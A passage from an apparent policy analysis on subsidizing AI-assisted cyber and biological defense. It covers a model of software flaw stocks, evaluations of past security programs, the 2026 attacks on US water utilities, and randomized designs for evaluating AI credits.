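Defenders also only have to remove the flaws that attackers' models can find and exploit, and a defender with a stronger model may be able to do that before attackers catch up. This proved difficult with Firefox. After Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview's help, the weaker GLM-5.3 still used an unpublished flaw in its attacks on the latest versions. But these attacks needed that flaw in addition to the ones revealed by Mozilla's fixes. Mozilla patched it on October 27, and Ament and colleagues expect the patch to make similar attacks harder. Removing a flaw that many attacks rely on can therefore help more than the number of remaining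 flaws suggests.

The evidence from curl is mixed on whether serious vulnerabilities are running out. Anthropic's scanner found only minor ones there in November, but a month earlier curl had fixed one of its worst vulnerabilities in years.

New code adds to the supply of vulnerabilities, and AI now writes much of it. CSIS cites a warning from unnamed experts that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10 percent of its coding work. Without a figure for human programmers doing the same tasks, this doesn't show that AI-written code is less safe. But even if AI halves the number of flaws per line, the number of new flaws rises by 50 percent if programmers produce three times as many lines. Brockman says that OpenAI has started to train its models to write more secure code and hopes to eliminate some types of vulnerability from new code. In its open letter, OpenAI still asks organizations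 to raise their standards for AI-generated code.

### An illustrative model of the stock of flaws

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how repairs and new flaws determine how long a subsidy's effect lasts. A collection of software has 1,000 flaws, and programmers add 20 a month. Without a subsidy, defenders remove 2 percent of the flaws each month, close to the upper limit for old flaws in OpenBSD. That is 20 flaws a month, so the total stays at 1,000. A subsidy raises the monthly removal rate to 10 percent.

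If *a* flaws arrive each month, defenders remove them at a rate *r*, and the total at the start is *F*₀, then after *t* months the total is

*a*/*r* + (*F*₀ − *a*/*r*) × e^(−*rt*).

The first term is the level the total approaches, and the second is the remaining distance from that level. With the subsidy, the total approaches 20/0.10, or 200 flaws. After six months it is 200 + 800 × e^(−0.6), or about 640, so the subsidy has reduced the total by about 360.

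When the payments end, the removal rate falls back to 2 percent and the number of flaws starts to climb toward 1,000 again. Half of the gain is gone after about 35 months and 70 percent after 60 months. Still, if one fewer flaw for one month counts as one unit of benefit, about 94 percent of the subsidy's total benefit comes after the last payment. Much of it comes after attackers have a comparable model, when each remaining flaw is more dangerous.

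Halving the number of new flaws to ten a month works much more slowly, but the total moves toward a permanently lower level of 500:

| What changes | After 6 months | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% removal for six months | 639 | 802 | 963 |
| 10% removal for as long as the subsidy lasts, without end | 639 | 222 | 200 |
| Half as many new flaws, permanently | 943 | 743 | 545 |
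| Half as many new flaws, for six months only | 943 | 969 | 994 |
| 10% removal for six months and half as many new flaws permanently | 594 | 552 | 510 |

The one-off subsidy leaves fewer flaws than permanently halving the number of new ones for about two and a half years, and its total benefit stays higher for about five years. A funder who mainly worries about the next few years would therefore choose the subsidy if both policies cost the same. Over ten years, the permanent halving brings about twice the benefit. Combining the two works especially well because the repairs clear the backlog and the lower number of new flaws keeps it from returning.

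The gain from a one-off subsidy lasts longest in software where people would otherwise fix few flaws. After the payments end, the gain halves every 0.69/*r* months, where *r* is the share of remaining flaws that defenders remove each month without a subsidy. If cheap public models raise *r* from 2 to 5 percent, the gain halves in 14 months instead of 35, because defenders would soon have found many of the same flaws anyway. This is a reason to subsidize work on neglected software rather than on projects with large security teams.

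If AI-written code raises the number of new flaws from 20 to 30 a month, the total is 684 when the six-month subsidy ends and climbs back above 1,000 about two years later. The subsidy still helps, because the total would be higher at every point without it. Someone who compares only the starting and final numbers would wrongly conclude that it failed.

The model treats all flaws as equally dangerous and equally hard to remove. In practice, defenders remove the easiest ones first, so the removal rate would probably fall during a long subsidy. The model also assumes that defenders can act on what they find. If a credit only produces reports for an overloaded maintainer, the removal rate stays at 2 percent and the total stays at 1,000.

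### Paying for fewer new flaws

Permanently reducing the number of new flaws requires changing how people write software, for example by writing new code in memory-safe languages. This worked for Android but took years. A funder could speed it up elsewhere by paying for training or for rewriting important programs.

Defenders can also use credits to check new code before its release instead of searching old code. Brockman says OpenAI uses its own tools to look for vulnerabilities in code changes before deploying them, and Anthropic expects the long-term benefit of stronger models to come from catching bugs at this stage. But the gain is small if defenders stop checking when the credits run out. In the model, halving the number of new flaws for six months leaves only about 57 fewer flaws, compared with 361 for removing flaws faster over the same period.

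It would therefore make sense to use credits to clear the backlog and a smaller grant to build automatic checks into a project's process for accepting new code. The project would later have to pay to run the checks, but they would cover only each new change, which is much smaller than the whole code base, and model prices have been falling. Some checks need no AI model. The funder could make part of the grant depend on whether the checks are still running a year after the credits end.

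Catching a flaw before release also means that nobody has to write an advisory or install a patch, and that attackers never get a published fix they can use to build an exploit. The model leaves out these advantages.

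## What has happened to attacks where defense was subsidized

Evaluations of defensive subsidies rarely measure whether fewer attacks succeed, although funders pay to remove flaws in the hope of that result. Most count the organizations that used a free service. Some count the flaws those organizations fixed, and a few measure exposure, meaning how much of a system attackers can still reach and exploit. Measuring prevented attacks also requires estimating how many would have happened without the subsidy, which almost nobody has done.

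Five earlier programs have run long enough to show the problem:

| Program | What it provides | Furthest level measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state and local cybersecurity grants, from 2022 | Money for security projects | Use | Nothing |
| OSS-Fuzz, from 2016 | Automated testing of open-source code | Flaws fixed | Nothing |
| Free scanning by the US agency CISA | Regular reports on exposed systems | Exposure | The same organizations earlier |
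| Let's Encrypt, from 2015 | Certificates that let websites encrypt traffic | Exposure | Earlier years |
| UK Active Cyber Defence, from 2016 | Removal of malicious sites, email and website checks | Attacks, in part | Other countries and other brands |

None has a comparison as good as the two unchanged bounty programs in the study of Google's 2024 reward increase.

### Counting users and repairs

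The most expensive of the five programs has the weakest evidence. In 2021, Congress set aside $1 billion for four years of state and local cybersecurity grants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, found that about $172 million had reached 33 states and territories by August 2024. The money paid for 839 projects, at roughly $205,000 each, which ranged from writing security policies to adding a second login step. We can't tell from the number of projects whether any of them kept an attacker out.

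Comparing states that got their money early with those that got it late might have shown more, but there was no national count of incidents. Hinchman told Congress for the GAO in May 2026 that national reporting requirements were still being developed and that nobody knew the full scope of incidents (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2026).

The evidence on OSS-Fuzz is better because it includes a count of repairs. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of malformed inputs and reports the ones that make the programs fail. Google said that by May 2025 the service had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. But it favors widely used projects, where other people also look for flaws, so some of these vulnerabilities would have been found anyway. Comparing projects that joined early with similar ones that joined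 later could help estimate how many.

At least one attacker took steps to evade OSS-Fuzz. In 2023, after spending two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression library, the attacker persuaded the people running the service to turn off a feature in its tests of the library. The change could have helped hide the back door that the attacker added the following year.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also reported repairs. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2022 describes Mail Check, a free service that helps organizations stop criminals from faking their email addresses. Schools that subscribed were more than four times as likely to have set up this protection securely as schools that didn't. But schools that sign up for an email security service probably care more about email security to begin with, so Mail Check may not explain the whole difference.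 According to NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* summary for the same year, users of its website checker also resolved 95 percent of more than 12,000 urgent findings. That is far higher than the patch rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but many of these repairs probably meant changing a setting or installing an existing update, which is much easier than writing a patch.

### Measuring exposure

CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* tells prospective members that organizations typically cut their risk and exposure by 40 percent in their first year of free scanning, but it doesn't explain how CISA measured this. Part of the drop could have nothing to do with the scans. Suppose the number of problems at each organization varies between 5 and 15, with an average of 10, and most sign up after a bad month, when they have 15. A year later the average across these organizations would be back near 10, about a third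 lower, even if everyone ignored the reports.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, an earlier and more careful analysis, looked only at the nearly 3,500 organizations that had enrolled before April 2022, so newcomers could not change the average. Security Boulevard's *CISA Cites Modest Progress in Reducing CVEs* (2023) reports that the average number of flaws that attackers were known to use fell by almost 20 percent, while exploitable services open to the internet, such as remote desktop access, fell by 1 percent or less.

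That difference matters because an attacker who can reach a badly protected device may not need a software flaw. There was still no comparison group of similar organizations without scanning, and many of the flaws may have disappeared through ordinary updates. The service also reached few of the places that might need it most. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, counted 165 enrolled utilities in July 2023, out of about 168,000.

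Let's Encrypt reached far more people for far less money. Websites need a certificate to encrypt their traffic, and before 2015 site owners usually had to buy one and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt made this free and automatic. By its own account, the share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent in February 2020. At that point it served 192 million websites on an annual budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site per year.

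The nonprofit behind it doesn't deserve credit for the whole rise in encryption. Google's Chrome browser began to label unencrypted sites "not secure" in the same period, which gave site owners another reason to switch. Nobody knows how many attacks the encryption prevented, because someone who secretly reads traffic on a public network rarely leaves a trace.

Criminals used the free certificates too. The security firm PhishLabs found that about half of phishing sites had a certificate in late 2018, up from a quarter a year earlier. This made the browser's padlock symbol a worse guide to whether a site was legitimate, though it doesn't mean that there was more phishing. Vetting every applicant would have kept some criminals out, but it would have meant giving up the automation that made the service so cheap.

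### Phishing in Britain

Active Cyber Defence comes closest to measuring attacks. Its takedown service finds malicious websites and asks the companies that host them to remove them. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.3 percent in June 2016 to 1.7 percent in December 2022. NCSC says it can't directly attribute the fall to takedowns, but it also says it has made Britain less attractive to scammers. *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026), by NCSC's contractor Netcraft, is less cautious and credits rapid takedowns with helping to bring the share down to between 1 and 2 percent today.

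Even if Netcraft is right, the share could have fallen only because phishers moved their sites abroad. A British victim can lose money to a page hosted in any country. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* found that the number of domain names used for phishing worldwide had risen by 38 percent, to a record of more than 1.5 million.

How quickly phishing sites disappear is a better sign of progress, because it limits the time they have to deceive people. The median phishing site hosted in Britain stayed up for seven hours in 2022, down from ten in 2021, and the number of such sites fell by about 30 percent.

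NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* report for 2019 says that HMRC, the tax authority, dropped out of the world's 20 most phished brands after it adopted controls against fake email and the takedown service kept removing phishing sites. Campaigns that imitated the vehicle licensing agency and TV Licensing rose as HMRC's ranking fell. In 2019, phishers ran 1,313 campaigns imitating TV Licensing and 1,277 imitating HMRC. The vehicle agency then added its own email and text-message controls, and campaigns against it dropped sharply in the middle of that year.

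This is stronger evidence than a single trend because the agencies added controls at different times. It suggests that the controls worked and that some attackers switched targets, as the models of attackers' behavior predict. NCSC treats the switching as speculation. It doesn't know how many campaigns would have imitated TV Licensing if HMRC had remained an easy target, so nobody knows how much of the benefit the switching cancelled.

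Later figures are harder to interpret. Takedowns of cryptocurrency investment scams fell from about 611,000 campaigns in 2021 to 151,000 in 2022. The median scam stayed up for only an hour, and NCSC suggests that attackers may have moved to types of fraud that last longer and pay better. But cryptocurrency prices also collapsed in 2022, which probably made the scams less convincing. As NCSC points out, a service may block more attacks because it has improved, or fewer because it has driven attackers elsewhere, so either a rise or a fall can look like success.

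Serious attacks on Britain increased over the same period. Kaye reports in *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* that the NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. This is weak evidence against Active Cyber Defence, because the program mainly targets common, high-volume attacks and a national total reveals little about any one program.

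### The AI Cyber Challenge

A competition can measure the share of flaws that are found, which these programs can't, because the organizers know how many there are. The US military agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI systems could find and patch flaws in open-source code without human help. It inserted flaws into real software and gave the teams' systems a limited time to search it.

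| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Inserted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the seven teams together found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes.

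The $152 covers only running the systems. It excludes the competition's $29.5 million in prizes, the years of work spent building the systems, and the work that follows a patch outside a competition. In the earlier Firefox example, review and release alone cost $1,500 per accepted fix, about ten times DARPA's figure for a whole task. A maintainer may also reject a patch that passes the organizers' tests.

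DARPA had the finalists publish their systems and offered another $1.4 million to teams that used them in important software. Trail of Bits, which came second, released a version of its system that runs on a laptop, and later supplied the engineers for OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. Theori, which came third, went on to sell AI security tools under the name Xint. DARPA's competition left behind free tools, commercial products and experienced people, but attackers can download the free tools too. Nobody has shown that the competition changed the number of attacks.

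### Why attack statistics can't settle it

Comparing the number of attacks before and after the credits of 2026 is not a reliable way to judge them, because the number varies too much by chance. Google's count of zero-days that attackers used is one of the best available series. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If such events happen independently at an average of 90 a year, chance alone typically moves the count by nine or ten, so the effect of a subsidy that prevented a tenth of them could not be distinguished from chance.

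Better defense can also raise the count of zero-days. Phones have become harder to break into, so some attackers now chain three or more flaws to do what once took fewer, and each flaw counts separately. Mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15 in 2025, partly for this reason and partly because researchers uncovered more complete chains.

Browsers are the most encouraging case. They accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days in 2025, a historic low, and Charrier and colleagues think this suggests that years of work on browser security have helped. They add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some browser attacks may have gone unnoticed. Attacks on business software and equipment reached a record 43 that year, or 48 percent of the total. Attackers may have moved from browsers to easier targets, but we can't tell from the figures whether the same groups made that switch.

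Attackers were exploiting Oracle's business software by August 9, 2025, weeks before a fix existed. In late September, Google began tracking an extortion campaign that followed these break-ins. Charrier and colleagues also see attackers widely exploiting flaws sooner after they are published, but give no figure.

Breach investigators ask how attackers got in, and their answers differ according to whose cases they see. Pesoli and colleagues cite the 2025 editions of two annual reports, which mostly cover 2024:

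| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

These figures are from before AI developers began handing out credits, so they can serve only as a baseline. A later fall in the share of break-ins through vulnerabilities could mean either fewer of those break-ins or the same number alongside more phishing.

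Ransom payments are no easier to interpret. The analysis firm Chainalysis traced about $1.25 billion in ransomware payments in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, a drop of 35 percent. The drop probably came from police action against large ransomware gangs and victims' growing refusal to pay. But if OpenAI had started its credits in January 2024, it could have pointed to the drop as proof that they worked.

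Such comparisons are even less reliable for the 2026 programs. Anthropic's first credits date from April and OpenAI's $1 billion offer from September, so any annual report published this year covers mostly earlier attacks. Attackers' models improved in the same months, and other support is changing too. Hinchman notes that the Department of Homeland Security asked for about 42 percent less money for infrastructure assessments and related work in 2027 than in 2026. The recipients are also a small share of all potential targets. WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found vulnerabilities at 277 water systems and worked with the utilities to address them. The country has nearly 170,000 such systems, so even perfect protection for 277 of them would hardly affect the national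 figures.

### The attacks on American water systems

The attacks of July 2026 hit water utilities, which OpenAI later put near the top of its list. Utilities had already received free warnings. On April 7, EPA (2026) and three other agencies announced that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting, and in some cases disrupting, equipment that water systems commonly use. The agencies updated the advice on July 22. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities* reports that a coordinated attack began four days later and disrupted water and wastewater operations in more than 30 Minnesota communities.

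By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains that the attackers reached industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, directly over the internet. They changed passwords and network addresses so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some places lost water pressure and others flooded. CISA (2026) adds that some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their systems by hand for long periods.

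In early August, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cited unnamed sources for its count of states. Later that month, CISA said that attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed systems in July. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) counts these systems as utilities, but one utility can own several systems, and attackers do not always compromise the systems they target.

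Officials suspected Iran but did not prove it was responsible. DiMolfetta (2026) obtained an industry memo that mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that it was behind the Minnesota attacks (*CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). In late August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still called the attribution uncertain. On December 4, Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that Iran-linked hackers were again targeting water and energy utilities.

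More utilities might have suffered without the free warnings, but the case shows how a subsidy can miss the weak point. The FBI and EPA's first advice was to take the controllers off the open internet and set strong passwords. To do that, a utility has to know that its controller is exposed and have someone change the connection, neither of which requires a better tool for finding software flaws.

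CISA's free scans might have missed many of the targeted controllers, because the scans cover the fixed public addresses of organizations that enroll and these controllers had their own cellular modems. Operators, vendors or installers had added the modems, sometimes without recording them, and CISA warned that even utilities with mature security might have missed some in their routine scans.

After the attacks, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help. It says that teams used this to check code and settings, and to develop and confirm fixes while the water kept running. That may have been valuable, but a comparison of attacks in 2026 would make it look as if the credits had caused attacks. Some utilities received credits because attackers had hit their state, so the comparison would find more attacks among recipients than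 among everyone else.

### Awarding credits by lottery

A funder can avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives help first. OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center starts with a small group and is meant to expand. If more utilities apply than the program can serve at once, it could help them in random order. All of them would eventually get help, and those still waiting would serve as a comparison group.

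Half of the applicants might start at once and the rest six months later. Researchers would compare all the utilities that won an early place with all those that didn't, whether or not the winners used their credits. Comparing only the active users would repeat the problem with the schools, because well-run utilities are more likely to use their credits.

A utility with a new AI tool may notice intrusions it would once have missed, which would make the credits look harmful. Outside inspectors should therefore check both groups in the same way, without knowing which utilities have credits. They could record how many controllers outsiders can reach, including through modems, and how many serious problems remain unfixed after six months. Utilities in both groups would also have to agree, when they apply, to report incidents, hours of manual operation and warnings to customers, since no complete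 national record exists.

The main difficulty is that serious incidents are rare. Let *p*₁ be the share of utilities with a bad outcome without credits and *p*₂ the share with them. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

utilities. With illustrative rates, the totals for both groups are:

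| Outcome | Without credits | With credits | Utilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously exposed after six months | 30% | 20% | 580 |
| Serious incident within a year | 1% | 0.5% | 9,300 |
| Serious incident within a year | 1% | 0.8% | 70,000 |
| Serious incident within a year | 0.1% | 0.05% | 94,000 |

An incident rate of 1 percent is probably too high. Attackers targeted 100 systems in July, an unusually bad month, and that was about 0.06 percent of the sector if each system belonged to a different utility. At a rate of 0.1 percent a year, the study would need more than half of the country's water systems, even if the credits cut incidents in half. But a study of exposure is feasible. Giving 290 utilities $100,000 in credits each would cost $29 million at list price, less than 3 percent of OpenAI's commitment.

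Unused credits increase the number of utilities a study needs. If only half of the winners use their credits, a program that halves incidents among its users lowers the rate among all winners only from 1 to 0.75 percent. The study then needs about 44,000 utilities instead of 9,300.

Utilities also share suppliers. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside companies, which could let attackers repeat a success across those companies' customers. If one utility uses its credits to find a fault and its supplier then corrects it everywhere, the utilities on the waiting list benefit too, and the credits look less useful than they are. Drawing lots among suppliers, so that all of a supplier's customers start together, avoids much of this bias. But customers with the same setup provide less information than the same number of unrelated utilities. With 20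 customers per supplier and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the sample has to be 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times as large, so the exposure study would need about 1,700 utilities.

Attackers who switch targets create the opposite error. Suppose half of 10,000 utilities receive credits, and each half would otherwise suffer 50 attacks in a year. If the credits only push 25 attacks from recipients to the others, recipients suffer 25 and the rest suffer 75. Comparing the two groups makes it look as if credits cut attacks by two-thirds, although the total is still 100.

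To detect this, the funder could give credits to most applicants in some groups, few in others and none in the rest. If utilities without credits are attacked more often in groups where most others have credits, attackers are probably switching targets. Grouping utilities by equipment may work better than grouping them by state, because attackers can search the whole country for one type of controller, as they seem to have done in July. This part of the study would again need a very large sample, so researchers might count login attempts on decoy controllers, since such attempts are much more common than successful attacks.

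The lottery could also test what kind of help works best. One group could receive credits, another the same credits plus an engineer's time, and a third cash of equal value. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a free training pilot that was meant for small and medium utilities but ended up with about as many large ones, which suggests that the funder should reserve places by size. Otherwise, the study might find that credits work well at utilities with their own security staff but reveal little about those with two engineers.

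## Subsidizing defense against biological threats

Once a programmer has written a patch, copying it to every user costs almost nothing, but a vaccine or drug can take much longer to reach patients than to design. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Cheaper AI for designing vaccines and proteins can therefore speed up a step that was already fast, and the same abilities may help someone cause harm.

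Suppose a vaccine takes one month to design, eight to test, and six to manufacture and distribute. A model that halves the design time saves two weeks out of 15 months, while shortening testing by a quarter saves two months. Official goals can leave out these slower stages. According to techUK's *UK Government launches ‘AI for Science Strategy’*, Britain wants to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030, a target that covers only the work before trials.

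AI could still save a lot of time if the drugs it helped design failed less often. According to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, developers would have to test an average of five candidates instead of ten for each working drug.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

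Economists call research grants and cheap model access push funding. They pay for effort, and the recipient keeps the subsidy even if the project fails. A purchase guarantee is pull funding, in which the funder pays for results by promising in advance to buy a product that meets certain standards.

Suppose developing a treatment costs $200 million and has a 10 percent chance of success. A grant costs the funder $200 million whether or not the treatment works. A purchase guarantee must offer about $2 billion above production costs to make the attempt worthwhile, but the funder pays only if the treatment works, so the average cost is the same. The guarantee works better when developers know more than the funder about their chances, because a company that privately puts its chances at 2 percent would take the grant but has no reason to pursue the guarantee. But a small laboratory may be unable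 to raise $200 million before it has anything to sell. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, therefore see guarantees as a supplement to grants.

A guarantee also protects a company from customers who could force its price down after it has invested. Suppose a firm spends $500 million on a factory that will make 100 million doses, at a further cost of $2 each. It needs $7 a dose to break even. Once the factory exists, a government can offer $4, and the firm will accept because recovering $200 million of its investment is better than recovering nothing. A firm that expects this will build a smaller factory or none at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a binding price set before the firm invests can solve it.

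### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known test of such a guarantee began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that this bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, supervised the program, which covered 73 countries.

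Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. They also received a share of the $1.5 billion as a bonus on their early sales. Kremer and colleagues explain that a simple bonus on every dose would have worked badly because a sole supplier with a small factory would eventually collect the whole fund, and a larger factory would only bring in the money sooner. The program instead tied each firm's share to the capacity it promised. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that committed to 30 million secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each made that commitment in 2010 and later promised more.

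By 2018, nearly half of the target children in the 73 countries had received the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimate that by early 2020 it had immunized more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives.

Those are estimates of the vaccine's effects, and the commitment may have caused only some of them. Vaccines for the strains common in developing countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual", since nobody knows when or at what price the vaccines would have arrived without the commitment.

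Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. But one comparison can't separate the effect of the commitment from other differences between the two vaccines, such as production problems or how much governments wanted them.

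The commitment could have been worthwhile even if it caused only a small part of that difference. Immunizing another 67 million children takes 201 million doses, which cost about $900 million at $3.50 each plus $1 for delivery. With the whole $1.5 billion fund included, the cost is about $200 per year of healthy life. If the commitment caused only a tenth of the difference, the cost rises to about $1,325. That is still highly cost-effective by the WHO's standard, which set the limit at average income per person, or $1,638 in Gavi's countries in 2009. But a donor who could have saved a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150 would have done better to spend the money there.

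The same question affects the dispute over price. Activists argued that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make, and both firms kept selling when the price fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of them would probably have taken less, but defend the higher price because a refusal would have led to so many deaths. They calculate that offering $2 would have been better only if the risk of refusal was below 1.5 percent, assuming that the donors' next-best use of the money cost $1,638 per year of healthy life. If it cost $150, offering $2 would have been better at any risk up to 25 percent.

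All three economists had helped to design the program, which gave them a stake in its reputation. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of public reviews of their paper, recommends further robustness checks on the estimates. The evidence supports using guarantees to expand production of a nearly finished vaccine, but it shows little about whether they can lead to the development of a new one. This matters for biodefense because many of the products are still at an early stage. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) found that the best design differs markedly depending on how far a product has progressed.

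### What AI companies are funding

AI companies mostly subsidize effort, by providing access to their models. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces free access for developers the company has vetted and separate access for selected government partners, but gives no dollar amount. The first participants include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up the development of vaccines against epidemics.

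OpenAI can narrow or withdraw this access, and it forbids using the model for dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. It asks governments to fund testing facilities and support emergency manufacturing capacity, which leaves governments with much of the expensive work.

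The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI and up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support from Anthropic (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The lab will start with early detection of threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies' share is not cash and that the announcement named no director, site or start date.

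The lab could end up with more credits than it can use. Suppose each candidate treatment takes £10,000 in credits to design and £100,000 in cash to test in a laboratory. The government's £100 million would then pay to test 1,000 candidates, and designing them would use only £10 million of the £200 million from the companies. Training new biology models could use far more, but somebody would still have to test what those models produced. The UK Government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a separate £1 billion government investment in physical capacity, five times the companies' maximum contribution to the lab.

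The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, gives grants. In September 2026, it announced more than $125 million for open scientific datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen justify the grants with the usual argument for funding public goods. The grants support health research in general, so only part of their benefit will go to biodefense.

### Red Queen Bio's plan

Red Queen Bio, a company that designs antibody drugs with AI, wants biological defense to grow along with AI. A press release from the biotechnology company AbTherx (2026) calls this "defensive co-scaling". It means identifying the threats AI could make possible and developing treatments as fast as the leading models improve. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Red Queen Bio has raised $36 million, including a $15 million round led by OpenAI. The company is starting with influenza and plans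 its first clinical trials in 2027.

Its founders want funding for defense to grow with AI as well. They doubt government budgets can grow that fast, so they want governments to create market incentives. They have looked to catastrophe insurance for ideas. The company has not published a formula linking defensive spending to AI progress.

Any such formula would need a good measure of AI's biological abilities. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines how far current tests of AI models are from estimating real-world risk. Turner and colleagues have received a grant to find out how well test scores track what people can do in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Until researchers know how well they do, a budget tied to test scores could grow much faster or slower than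 the danger.

Spending can also grow faster than anyone can use it. A budget that doubled every six months would be 16 times as large after two years, but the supply of factories, trial sites and trained staff can't grow that quickly. Much of the money could raise the price of existing capacity instead of adding more.

Red Queen's drugs might ease this constraint. Its chief executive, Nikolai Eroshenko, argues that antibodies that bind more tightly to a virus work at lower doses. If a better design cut the dose by 90 percent, the same factory could protect ten times as many people. AI would contribute much more this way than by shortening the design stage by a few weeks, although trials would still have to show that the smaller dose works.

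### How biology differs from software

| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Hours to months for a patch, and often months more to install it | Sometimes days to design a vaccine, then months or years of trials and production |
| Detection of attackers | Attempts often leave records | Illness may be the first sign, and an attack can look like a natural outbreak |
| Reach of the benefit | One patch can protect every user | Each person needs a dose, but vaccination can also protect others |
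| Checking who is a defender | Applicants can show that they control the code or network | Defensive and harmful research can look alike, though many defenders are known institutions |

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers more than defenders because physical defenses don't improve as fast as computing. Physical limits also slow attackers, who need materials, equipment and skill. But an attacker can prepare in secret for years and needs to succeed only once, while defenders may have to protect millions of people within months. If open-weight biology models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI measured in cybersecurity, defenders who began designing a vaccine at the start of that lag would usually not have it ready by the end.

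Weak detection makes deterrence harder, because an attacker who expects to remain anonymous has little fear of punishment. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats identifying the attacker as a form of deterrence in itself. AI developers can sometimes notice an attack while it is being prepared. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, which Anthropic disclosed, of people who concealed what country they were in and asked Claude to help them enhance pathogens or toxins. Developers can't monitor such requests to open-weight models.

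A contagious disease, unlike a thief, doesn't switch to new victims when somebody gets protection. Vaccinating one person often makes infection less likely for others. This benefit to others is a better reason to subsidize defenses against contagious disease than to subsidize many computer defenses, but it also tempts people to rely on everyone else's vaccination.

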